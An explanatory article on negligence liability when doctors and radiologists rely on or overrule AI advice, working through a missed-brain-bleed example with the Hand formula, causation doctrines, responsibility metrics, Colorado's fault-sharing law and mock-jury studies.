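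Suppose that, in a test, radiologists catch 98% of the large bleeds an AI detector misses but only 40% of the faint ones. A radiologist who misses a large bleed would then need to explain why. Missing a faint one is little evidence of carelessness by itself, though she may still have been careless, for example if she never opened the images. If her hospital gave her far less time than radiologists had in the test, even a missed large bleed may be more the hospital's fault than hers.

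## Working out whether reliance was careless and whether it caused the harm

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the radiologist was careless and that this caused the injury. The two questions depend on different probabilities. In the scan case, under fairly ordinary assumptions, the radiologist was clearly careless but, oddly, owes the patient nothing.

### The Hand formula applied to the scan case

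Under the Hand formula, B < P × L, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the reduction in the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Judge Learned Hand proposed the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore.

The precaution in the scan case is a second look at the images after the radiologist has overruled the AI system's flag. Suppose that:

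- 5% of scans show a bleed.
- The software catches 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans.
- The radiologist catches 80% of bleeds and also wrongly reports one on 5% of healthy scans.
- Their errors are independent, so a bleed that the software misses is no harder for her to see than any other.
- A second look costs £100 and catches 40% of the bleeds she missed.
- A missed bleed costs £200,000 on average.

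Of 10,000 scans, 500 show a bleed and 9,500 don't. The software flags 475 of each, so its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong, is 50%. The radiologist's own readings then divide the scans like this:

| The software | The radiologist | Scans | Bleeds among them | Chance of a bleed | Value of a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a bleed | Sees a bleed | 404 | 380 | 94% | Not needed, as she reports it |
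| Flags a bleed | Sees nothing | 546 | 95 | 17% | £13,900 |
| Finds nothing | Sees a bleed | 471 | 20 | 4% | £3,400 |
| Finds nothing | Sees nothing | 8,579 | 5 | 0.06% | £47 |

When she rejects a flag, there is still a 17% chance of a bleed. A second look is therefore worth 0.174 × 0.4 × £200,000, or about £13,900, and skipping it to save £100 is careless. She would be right to reject such flags five times out of six, but that doesn't excuse skipping the check.

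If the radiologist and the software both find nothing, the burden of a second look outweighs its benefit, so skipping it isn't careless under the formula. The third row covers a radiologist who suspects a bleed but defers to the software. On the same assumptions, she too is careless if she doesn't look again before deferring.

Without the software, the chance of a bleed on a scan she reads as clear would be about 1.1%, and a second look would be worth about £880. Under the formula, she would have to re-examine every scan she reads as clear. With the software, she needs to re-examine only the 6% of those scans that it flags.

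### How much depends on the assumptions

At these prices, a second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 800. After a flag is rejected, the chance is so far above that level that a second look would still be worthwhile if the figures changed a lot. In a hospital where only 1% of scans show a bleed, 84% of flags are false, but looking again after rejecting a flag is still worth about £3,100.

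The radiologist might answer that this scan looked unusually clear. Since half of all flags are right, she would need to have seen something about 800 times as likely in a healthy brain as in a bleeding one. Her ordinary "no bleed" reading is only about five times as likely in a healthy brain as in a bleeding one.

Delay is a better argument, because most of these patients have no bleed and some have a clot that needs t-PA quickly. But the delay would outweigh the benefit only if it cost more than about £16,700 on average for each patient without a bleed.

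The conclusion about scans that both the software and the radiologist clear is much less certain. It reverses if a missed bleed costs more than about £430,000, and it may reverse if both tend to miss the same faint bleeds. If the radiologist misses 60% of the bleeds that the software misses, a second look is worth about £140, but that falls back to £70 if the second look catches only 20% of these difficult cases.

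Radiologists aren't expected to work this out while a stroke patient is waiting, but a hospital can do it once, with its own figures. It can then turn the answer into a rule, such as requiring a second reading whenever a radiologist rejects the AI's flag. If the hospital had the figures but made no such rule, the patient could argue that it was careless too.

### Careless, but not liable

The patient must normally show that the injury probably wouldn't have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The second look that the radiologist skipped would have caught the bleed only 40% of the time, so the patient would probably have received t-PA anyway, and the claim fails.

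Across 10,000 scans, re-examining every rejected flag would cost about £55,000 and catch 38 of the 95 missed bleeds, avoiding losses of £7.6 million. But each of the 95 patients has only a 40% chance of being one of the 38, so none can show that re-examination would probably have caught their bleed. The radiologist therefore owes no damages for failing to re-examine the flags, even though the negligence rule requires her to do so.

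The test can also overcompensate patients. If a second look caught 60% of missed bleeds, all 95 patients could recover full damages, totalling £19 million, although the carelessness had caused only £11.4 million of harm. Douer and Meyer (2023) object in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that this all-or-nothing rule treats a slightly more probable explanation as certain.

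An alternative is to compensate patients for the lost chance. Each of the 95 would receive 40% of £200,000, or £80,000, and the total would equal the harm caused. Some American states, including Massachusetts, allow such claims in medical cases. The House of Lords refused one in *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), in which a hospital's delay had deprived a boy with an injured hip of a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. He received no damages for the disability, because it would probably have happened anyway.

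A real patient wouldn't have to accept the average, though. Suppose a third of the missed bleeds are plain, and a second look catches 90% of those but only 15% of the faint ones. The average is still 40%, but a patient whose scan shows a plain bleed can prove causation. Expert witnesses would look at the images to decide which kind of bleed it was.

The patient could also name a different precaution. If a repeat scan would have caught 90% of missed bleeds, failing to order one probably caused the harm. But a repeat scan costs more and delays treatment more, so it is harder to prove that skipping it was careless. The patient must also show that catching the bleed would have helped. If a precaution works 60% of the time and correct treatment then avoids the injury 80% of the time, the combined chance is 48%, which is below half, so the claim fails again.

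### Material contribution

English law sometimes relaxes the but-for test. Mishcon de Reya explains that a "material contribution" to the damage can be enough when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

Suppose a patient with a brain bleed suffers permanent damage if treatment starts more than 30 minutes late. The developer's carelessness delays the AI alert by 20 minutes, the hospital's careless rota adds 20 more, and an outside radiologist who ignores the alert adds another 20. If any one delay were removed, treatment would still have been 40 minutes late, so each defendant can argue that its own carelessness made no difference. The doctrine of material contribution prevents all three from escaping liability with that argument.

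The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added this principle to the final version of its Legal Statement and saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. English courts already use it in industrial disease cases and some clinical negligence cases.

Material contribution wouldn't help the patient in the scan case. Skipping a second look contributed to the injury only if that look would have caught the bleed. A 40% chance of catching it means that skipping the look increased the risk of damage, which isn't the same as contributing to the damage. English courts accept increased risk as enough only in a narrow group of cases, mainly those about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Material contribution also requires a breach of duty, so it doesn't help a patient when everyone took reasonable care.

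### When the records are missing

Much of the evidence about reliance is in the hospital's computers. Logs may show when the flag appeared, which version of the software produced it, and how long the radiologist had the images open. If the hospital should have kept these records and didn't, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing records would have hurt the hospital's case.

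The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010). A shipping company had failed in its duty to measure the noise its crew worked in, which made a crew member's claim for hearing loss difficult to prove. The court held that in such a case a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

American federal courts apply a stricter test when electronic records are lost. A judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep them from its opponent. A hospital that routinely deletes AI logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU's AI Act, would normally avoid that instruction unless it deleted them to damage the patient's case.

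An adverse inference can also fill only the gap left by the missing record. If the log is gone, a court might infer that the radiologist never opened the images, which would help prove carelessness. The court would still have to decide whether looking at them would have revealed the bleed. Losing the scan would be more serious for the hospital, because nobody could tell whether the bleed was plain or faint. The EU's new product liability rules go further, with presumptions of defect and causation against developers.

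### Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark

Researchers have tried to define careless reliance more precisely than a court's idea of reasonable conduct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two mistakes: following the AI system too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(the person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own).

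The right level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and always chooses the answer with the better expected result.

Suppose two radiologists, Adams and Baker, each disagree with the software on 100 scans. For each radiologist, 50 of the scans come from a new scanner, and the software is right on 45 of them. The other 50 come from an old scanner, and the software is right on only 10.

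| How the radiologist decides | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own reading | 45 |
| Always follows the software | 55 |
| Follows it on the new scanner only (the ideal) | 85 |
| Adams: follows it half the time, at random | 50 |
| Baker: follows it on all 50 new-scanner scans and 30 of the others | 67 |

Adams has exactly the right reliance level, 50%, but does worse than someone who follows the software blindly. Her entire shortfall of 35 answers is "discrimination loss", which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Baker relies on the software far too much, following it 80 times, but still does better than Adams. She got 67 answers right, the most anyone could have at that level of reliance, so her entire shortfall of 18 is "reliance loss".

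Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, which here is 85 − 55 = 30. The method can also weight a missed bleed much more heavily than a false alarm.

In one experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. A reanalysis found that they followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If radiologists behave the same way, a general warning that the software can make mistakes won't help much. They would need to know *which* scans it gets wrong, and the developer or hospital usually has to tell them.

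The method needs many decisions with known correct answers and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. One illustration in the paper uses 4,000 decisions by 200 people. When nearly every case is different, as with medical images, even the ideal performance is hard to estimate, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds.

A court therefore couldn't calculate a radiologist's reliance level from one scan. The concept has no meaning for a scan on which she and the software agreed from the start. But the method could produce good evidence against a hospital whose staff had followed the software on the old scanner for years. An expert could also use the underlying idea to explain what an ideal reader would have done with a particular flag, as the calculation with the Hand formula does.

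### Qi and colleagues' measure of blame

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure blame by comparing an action with an alternative. If *a* is what someone did and *a′* is what they could have done, the blameworthiness of *a* is

max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}.

The formula then reduces this figure if the action saved money or time. It doesn't specify by how much, so a hospital and a patient could agree on every probability and still disagree about the blame.

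The method applies to software that decides cases itself when it is confident and passes uncertain ones to a person. Suppose a hospital lets such a system clear scans, and the rate of missed bleeds rises from 2% to 3%. Under this method, the blameworthiness of adopting the system is one percentage point, before any discount for faster results. This measure suits a claim that the hospital was careless to introduce the system.

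For an individual error, Qi and colleagues ask whether a person deciding alone would have made the same mistake. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a weak image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. Of 158 errors, 73 were "avoidable" because the stronger model would have been right. In another 83, the stronger model would also have been wrong, but the weak one did not flag the case for help. In the last two, it did.

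For the 83 errors, the method places responsibility on the AI and on whoever designed its system for requesting help. No court would hold the AI liable, and the designers would have a strong defence to a negligence claim, since asking for help would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend the result by arguing that a responsible AI system should always consider asking. That might justify a regulator fining the developer, but it doesn't show that the developer caused the patient's injury.

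To use the method on a single decision, a court has to know what the person would have done without the AI. The researchers could run their substitute doctor on every image, but with a real radiologist, the best evidence is an opinion she recorded before seeing the AI's result. The method also fits advisory software badly, because a radiologist who makes every final decision is involved whether or not the system requests human input.

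### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the outcome comes uniquely from the human. When the software advises and the person decides, the human's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the person's decision and Y is the software's output. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, a measure of how hard it is to predict, and H(X|Y) is how hard it remains to predict once the output is known. If the output reveals nothing about the decision, the share is 100%. If it reveals the decision completely, the share is zero.

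In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. The researchers made the task harder for half of them. Each student had help from a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The model predicted the share that someone making the best use of each system would have:

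| Student's ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |

The ideal human share shrinks as the system outperforms the person, which supports the argument that a nominal overseer shouldn't carry all the blame. But low-ability students with the strong system contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system. A large causal share therefore doesn't show whether the person's contribution was any good. Nor is someone who overrules better software without a reason excused because their ideal share was small.

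The measure also counts agreement with the AI as dependence on it. In the scan case, a radiologist who never looked at the AI results would have a share of only about 84%, because she and the software often detect the same bleeds. If both were always right, her share would be zero even though she had done all her own work. The measure is reasonable for assessing what the human adds, but a court usually wants to know what influenced her.

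The model needs many decisions made under stable conditions, with little learning or tiredness, so Douer and Meyer accept that it can't be applied to a single past event. Their 2023 paper offers two measures that can be applied to one. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the second how reasonable the decision was.

Douer and Meyer's worked example is close to the scan case. The probability of a problem is 72% based only on the system's warning, 1% based only on what the person observes, and 8% based on both. The person rejects the warning, but the warning turns out to have been right. Douer and Meyer calculate that the person supplied 79% of the information and that the rejection was entirely reasonable, since accepting the warning had a higher expected loss than rejecting it.

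To use either measure in court, an expert would have to put a number on how strongly the image suggested a healthy brain, and the radiologist probably never recorded one.

The reasonableness score also depends on the units used, because it is e raised to the power of the difference in expected value between what the person did and the best option. In the scan case, skipping the second look after rejecting a flag loses about £13,800 on average. The omission scores practically zero if that loss is measured in pounds, but 99% if it is measured in millions of pounds. Unless the law fixed the scale in advance, each side's expert could choose one that favoured their case. The Hand formula avoids this problem because it gives the same answer in any currency.

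### Dividing the loss

Once a court finds that several parties caused the harm, it must decide how much each pays. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules.

Suppose a patient loses $200,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on a developer that has gone bankrupt and 40% on a hospital. Under proportionate liability, the hospital pays $80,000 and the patient bears the rest of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $200,000 from the hospital, which then has little hope of recovering $120,000 from the developer. English law generally applies joint and several liability. Some American states apply it only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%.

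The victim's own fault can also reduce or eliminate compensation. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 10% at fault receives 10% less. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault receives nothing. Others bar the claim once the victim's share of fault reaches 50% or 51%, so a victim just below the threshold can recover about half the loss, while one who reaches it recovers nothing.

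People who use AI for themselves may share the blame for a bad outcome, though patients rarely do for a misread scan. Mishcon de Reya reports an example from the UK taskforce in which someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce that person's damages.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

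Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* addresses how to divide fault between developers and deployers. It became law in May 2026, replacing the state's earlier AI Act, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment, housing and public benefits.

The fault-sharing rule applies only to claims under state anti-discrimination law. If an automated system materially influenced a discriminatory decision, a court must decide how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves existing rules in place. A rejected borrower could benefit from the rule if a credit score was unlawfully discriminatory, but not if it was only carelessly produced. The rule normally wouldn't cover a claim over a missed brain bleed either.

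A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If a bank used a loan-scoring tool to choose job applicants, the developer would probably not share the liability. The output must also have affected the outcome and been more than a trivial factor in it. The attorney general may issue rules on what counts as material influence, and those rules may include presumptions that could make it easier to prove than ordinary causation.

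The law also voids indemnity clauses that require a bank to cover a developer's liability for the developer's own part in unlawful discrimination, or a developer to cover a bank's. Both can still buy insurance. This addresses the American Medical Association's complaint about vendors' contracts, but only for discrimination.

The statute gives courts no method for calculating relative fault. According to Davis Polk, it also drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, which courts might have used as a standard. Guo and colleagues' distinction could help courts divide the fault. The lender would bear more of it if its staff followed a score in cases that the developer had warned about, while the developer would bear more if nobody outside the company could have known which scores were unreliable.

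Deployers must keep records for at least three years to show they complied with the law. A rejected applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". That standard for reviewers is a reasonable short definition of careful reliance. These duties mostly don't apply to hospitals' clinical decisions or to medical devices that the FDA oversees.

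### How mock jurors reassign the software's share

Legal rules for dividing fault assume that jurors first decide who was at fault and by how much. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 American adults and four invented cases involving generative AI. In one, an editor used a chatbot for work, and it later leaked an author's manuscript. In another, an AI system deleted a company's data.

Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that the system isn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, after which they could change their answers.

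About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave the same answer in the manuscript case, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share rose in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
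| The victim and user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Under comparative negligence, the victim of a $100,000 loss would receive $90,000 from the first participant and $75,000 from the third, though they had originally agreed about everything.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the analysed answers. In 73% of these, some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both when the AI was removed. That figure assumes that the deployer should have absorbed the AI's whole share. If a proportional increase in the remaining parties' shares counts as neutral, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people judge the others, because simple arithmetic would produce a proportional increase anyway. Even so, a user could end up paying for faults that jurors had first attributed to the software, much as Elish's moral crumple zone would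 predict.

Learning the financial consequences changed few verdicts. Among participants who heard about a rule with a threshold, 3.9% of answers moved across it, compared with 2.3% in the group that heard only about rules without one. Nine of those ten changes helped the victim. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid a complete bar on compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the level needed for full liability, and justified it with an assumption that wasn't in the case description. Across all four rules, the estimated shift towards the victim was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

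This is only weak evidence that thresholds don't matter, because many participants had little reason to cross one. In the test of contributory negligence, only 23% of the initial answers were in the range the researchers had chosen as suitable for detecting the effect. The participants also worked alone, while real jurors hear lawyers argue and then try to persuade each other. The study treated developer and deployer as one party, on the assumption that companies divide liability between themselves by contract, but Colorado's ban on certain indemnities limits their ability to do this.

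Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A victim could then collect from a wealthy deployer even if jurors had shifted much of the blame to a user with no money. The rule wouldn't help if jurors found the deployer blameless. It also wouldn't restore the money lost in the 24% of answers blaming the AI in which only the victim absorbed the blame, because a court deducts the victim's share of the blame from the damages before anyone pays.

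## How jurors and medical experts judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A court must decide whether the doctor was careless before it divides the damages. In the United States, a jury usually makes that decision. Its members have no medical training and must choose between the two sides' experts. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles whether the doctor met the standard of care.

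Many American claims settle, but even then the outcome depends partly on what lawyers think a jury would do. So researchers have asked members of the public, and some doctors, to judge hypothetical cases.

### Standard and unusual doses

Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that doctors would be safest from liability if they used AI only to confirm standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a scenario from Price, Gerke and Cohen. A hospital routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses, and a doctor consults it about a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment harms the patient.

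About 2,000 American adults each read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The main analysis used 1,356 of them. Most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks, but including everyone gave the same pattern.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults, and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, some of whom answered in 2024. The laypeople imagined themselves as jurors and the physicians as medical experts in a malpractice case. The average ratings were:

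| The AI recommends | The doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| The standard dose | Rejects it and gives the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| The unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| The unusual dose | Rejects it and gives the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

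All four groups thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was unusual, the doctor's choice made no meaningful difference to their judgments. The Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it, but none of the later groups had a significant preference.

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps to explain this. In 2020, following the AI's advice added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.68. In 2023, the figures for Americans were 0.42 and 0.29. A doctor who accepts standard advice gets both benefits, and one who rejects it gets neither. When the advice is unusual, the doctor gets only one benefit either way, so the two choices get similar ratings.

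This contradicts part of the earlier prediction, because a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose gained no protection by doing so. In a real case, though, that doctor might never face a jury, because a judge who thought the standard dose was clearly correct could dismiss the claim.

Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common. The replication found the same pattern, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The 2020 figures therefore probably overstate how much a doctor now risks by disagreeing with AI. The smaller gap doesn't prove that Americans had become less impressed by AI, because the two teams recruited through different survey companies and worded the question slightly differently. Even the newer answers are two or three years old, and the software has improved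 enormously since then.

### Doctors as judges of other doctors

The German physicians were more lenient than the American public, by about two-thirds of a point on average. They also seemed to give less weight to standard care. They rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one, and the experiment did not establish that giving the standard dose made them judge the doctor more favorably. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians, like the public, gave weight to both the AI's advice and standard care. But the physicians' answers fit about as well with a simpler rule, which is to follow the AI.

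The physician sample was also too small to show that accepting or rejecting unusual advice makes no difference to physicians' judgments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.75 points in favour of accepting it. The upper end is as large as the difference the same physicians saw between accepting and rejecting standard advice. The physicians all worked at academic hospitals, and many may never have served as court experts.

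Other research suggests that doctors think less of colleagues who rely on AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a physician treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale, the physician's clinical skill averaged 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main aid. The public has similar doubts, though they seem milder. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned any use of AI.

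These results are compatible with the German ones. In the chemotherapy case, the hospital had already adopted the system and every doctor consulted it, so participants compared how doctors responded to its advice. The Johns Hopkins clinicians compared a doctor who used AI with one who apparently didn't, and nobody had been harmed. An expert witness could think a good doctor shouldn't need the software and still find it unreasonable to ignore a correct warning from it. A doctor who consults a chatbot on her own initiative may therefore get less sympathy from an expert than one who follows the hospital's official tool.

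### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The chemotherapy experiments produced a rating of 4.74 out of 7 rather than a verdict, and they didn't include a doctor who had no AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues addressed both problems in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults. Participants answered one yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

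Of these participants, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist in each:

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
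| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of its "nothing found" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the missed-bleed case, the share who sided against the radiologist rose from 56.3% without AI to 72.9% when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls this increase an "AI penalty". When the AI had also missed the bleed and its error rate was not disclosed, the share was 50.0%, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

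The cancer case followed the same pattern, but the error rates made less difference. With about 136 people in each group, the fall from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have been reacting to the diseases themselves or to the severity of the outcomes. The delayed cancer diagnosis led to the patient's death, and jurors who hear about a death may give less weight to error rates.

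### What error rates tell a jury

Bernstein thinks people assume "that AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that telling them its error rates corrects this. This is plausible, because a juror sees the one flag that turned out to be right and not the many others that radiologists rightly dismissed. A radiologist defending her decision should want the jury to know about those.

However, the participants who heard the rate may have overcorrected. Once they knew that half the flags were wrong, they were no harsher on the radiologist than people who had not read about any AI. But a patient's lawyer would point out that, as the Hand formula calculation shows, a flag that is right half the time is still a very good reason to look again.

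The 1% figure could mislead jurors in another way. If only 1% of a hospital's head scans show a bleed, a program that marks every scan clear would miss every bleed and still have a false omission rate of 1%. Jurors also need to know how common bleeds are and what share of them the software catches. An expert could present these figures in a table of 1,000 patients, which is easier to follow than a list of percentages.

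The experiment tested only one rate for each kind of error, and both rates helped the defence. If only 5% of a detector's flags were wrong, evidence of that rate might hurt the radiologist, but Bernstein's team didn't test that. If a hospital collects error rates to protect its staff, patients' lawyers will probably use them too.

### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then used the scan case to test whether the radiologist's workflow also matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 participants judged the radiologist who had overruled the AI's correct flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

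The second figure is close to the 56.3% from the no-AI version of the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. The experiment can't show why; participants may have credited the radiologist for looking twice, forming an independent opinion, or both. If the credit was only for the independent opinion, a brief note made before the AI result appears might be enough. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the software misses the abnormality too.

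The radiologist in this case missed the bleed both times, so reading twice did not help the patient. In the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's did not make clinicians more accurate either. A hospital could therefore spend radiologists' time on a procedure that makes them look more careful to a jury but catches few extra bleeds. That time would be better spent on second looks at scans where a radiologist has rejected the AI's flag.

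### Blame for the hospital

Patients can also blame the hospital, and AI seems to make that more likely. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments on this that Choi, Kim and colleagues published in 2026. The first compared the public's reactions to hospital injuries caused by an AI system, a human doctor, or both. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

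The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one version, the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In another, the AI produced a result for the doctor to review or build on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third version and said they were less likely to complain.

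In the missed-bleed experiment, an AI system that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly change how people judged her. Those participants were judging an individual, while the participants here were judging an organisation, which may explain the different result. People may think that a hospital that brings in software becomes responsible for its mistakes, but that the doctor remains just as responsible as before. That would fit the argument for holding deployers legally responsible, though public opinion is only modest support for a legal rule.

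The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice only if the description is true. A hospital that advertises close collaboration while giving doctors a few seconds to review each result might receive fewer complaints at first, but computer logs of those review times would damage its case in court.

### Pressure to agree and defensive testing

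Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor who disagrees with AI advice takes a legal risk, especially if the AI recommends standard care or has correctly detected an abnormality. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree, and that patients and the health system then pay for the follow-up tests.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 (32.3%) of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding inside the skull were concerned about their legal position when they overrode it. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

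Defensive medicine is a familiar response to such worries. According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), extra tests and referrals to specialists can give a physician added protection against a negligence claim. A radiologist who doubts an AI flag could recommend another scan without deciding whether the flag is correct. It is still a prediction that radiologists will respond to AI this way. The mock-jury experiments measured jurors' opinions and the survey measured radiologists' worries, but neither counted the scans radiologists ordered.

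Some extra checking would also be good medicine, even if a radiologist does it out of fear. On the Hand formula figures, a second look after rejecting a flag is worth far more than it costs. Testing becomes wasteful when the chance of finding anything is too small to justify the cost, the delay and the patient's worry.

A doctor's legal risk depends on how often patients come to harm as well as on how jurors react afterwards, as Tobia and colleagues point out. The earlier figures show how much this matters. Suppose every missed bleed led to a trial, and the share of juries that found against the radiologist matched the experiment's results without error rates. The figures below are for 10,000 scans, of which 500 show a bleed:

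| How the radiologist works | Missed bleeds | Verdicts against her |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 56 |
| With AI, but keeps her own reading every time | 100 | 72 |
| With AI, and looks again whenever she rejects a flag | 62 | 44 |
| With AI, and accepts every flag | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The software makes her legal position worse if she ignores it and better if she looks again at the scans it flags. On these numbers, her legally safest course is to accept every flag, but that would be bad for patients. She would report bleeding on 451 scans that she had correctly read as clear, and some of those patients would have a clot and not get t-PA.

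Those patients could sue her too, so the table leaves out part of her risk. Nobody has tested that case on mock jurors. The chemotherapy results suggest jurors might be forgiving, because participants rated doctors who followed harmful AI advice fairly highly. If so, jurors would punish a radiologist much more for wrongly rejecting a flag than for wrongly accepting one, even if the injuries were equally bad. A mock-jury experiment on a clot patient who missed treatment because of a false alarm would be more useful than another on a missed bleed.

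### How a real trial would differ

All of these participants read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors would see the scan, probably with one expert pointing to the bleed and the other side's expert explaining how easy it was to miss. Nobody in the experiments disputed the error rates or whether the software suited the patient. Tobia and colleagues raise the possibility that laypeople tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI, which would increase the penalty for disagreeing with it. That penalty could also shrink if a good defence expert explained false alarms in every case.

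Deliberation could widen these differences. Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random and adopt the view that most of them held at the start. If 72.9% of the public would side against the radiologist, at least seven of the 12 would start out against the radiologist in about 92% of juries. If 48.8% would, the figure is about 36%. A gap of 24 percentage points between individuals would then become a gap of 57 between juries. This is only a rough guide because jurors don't always follow the initial majority, but a modest effect in a survey could decide many trials.

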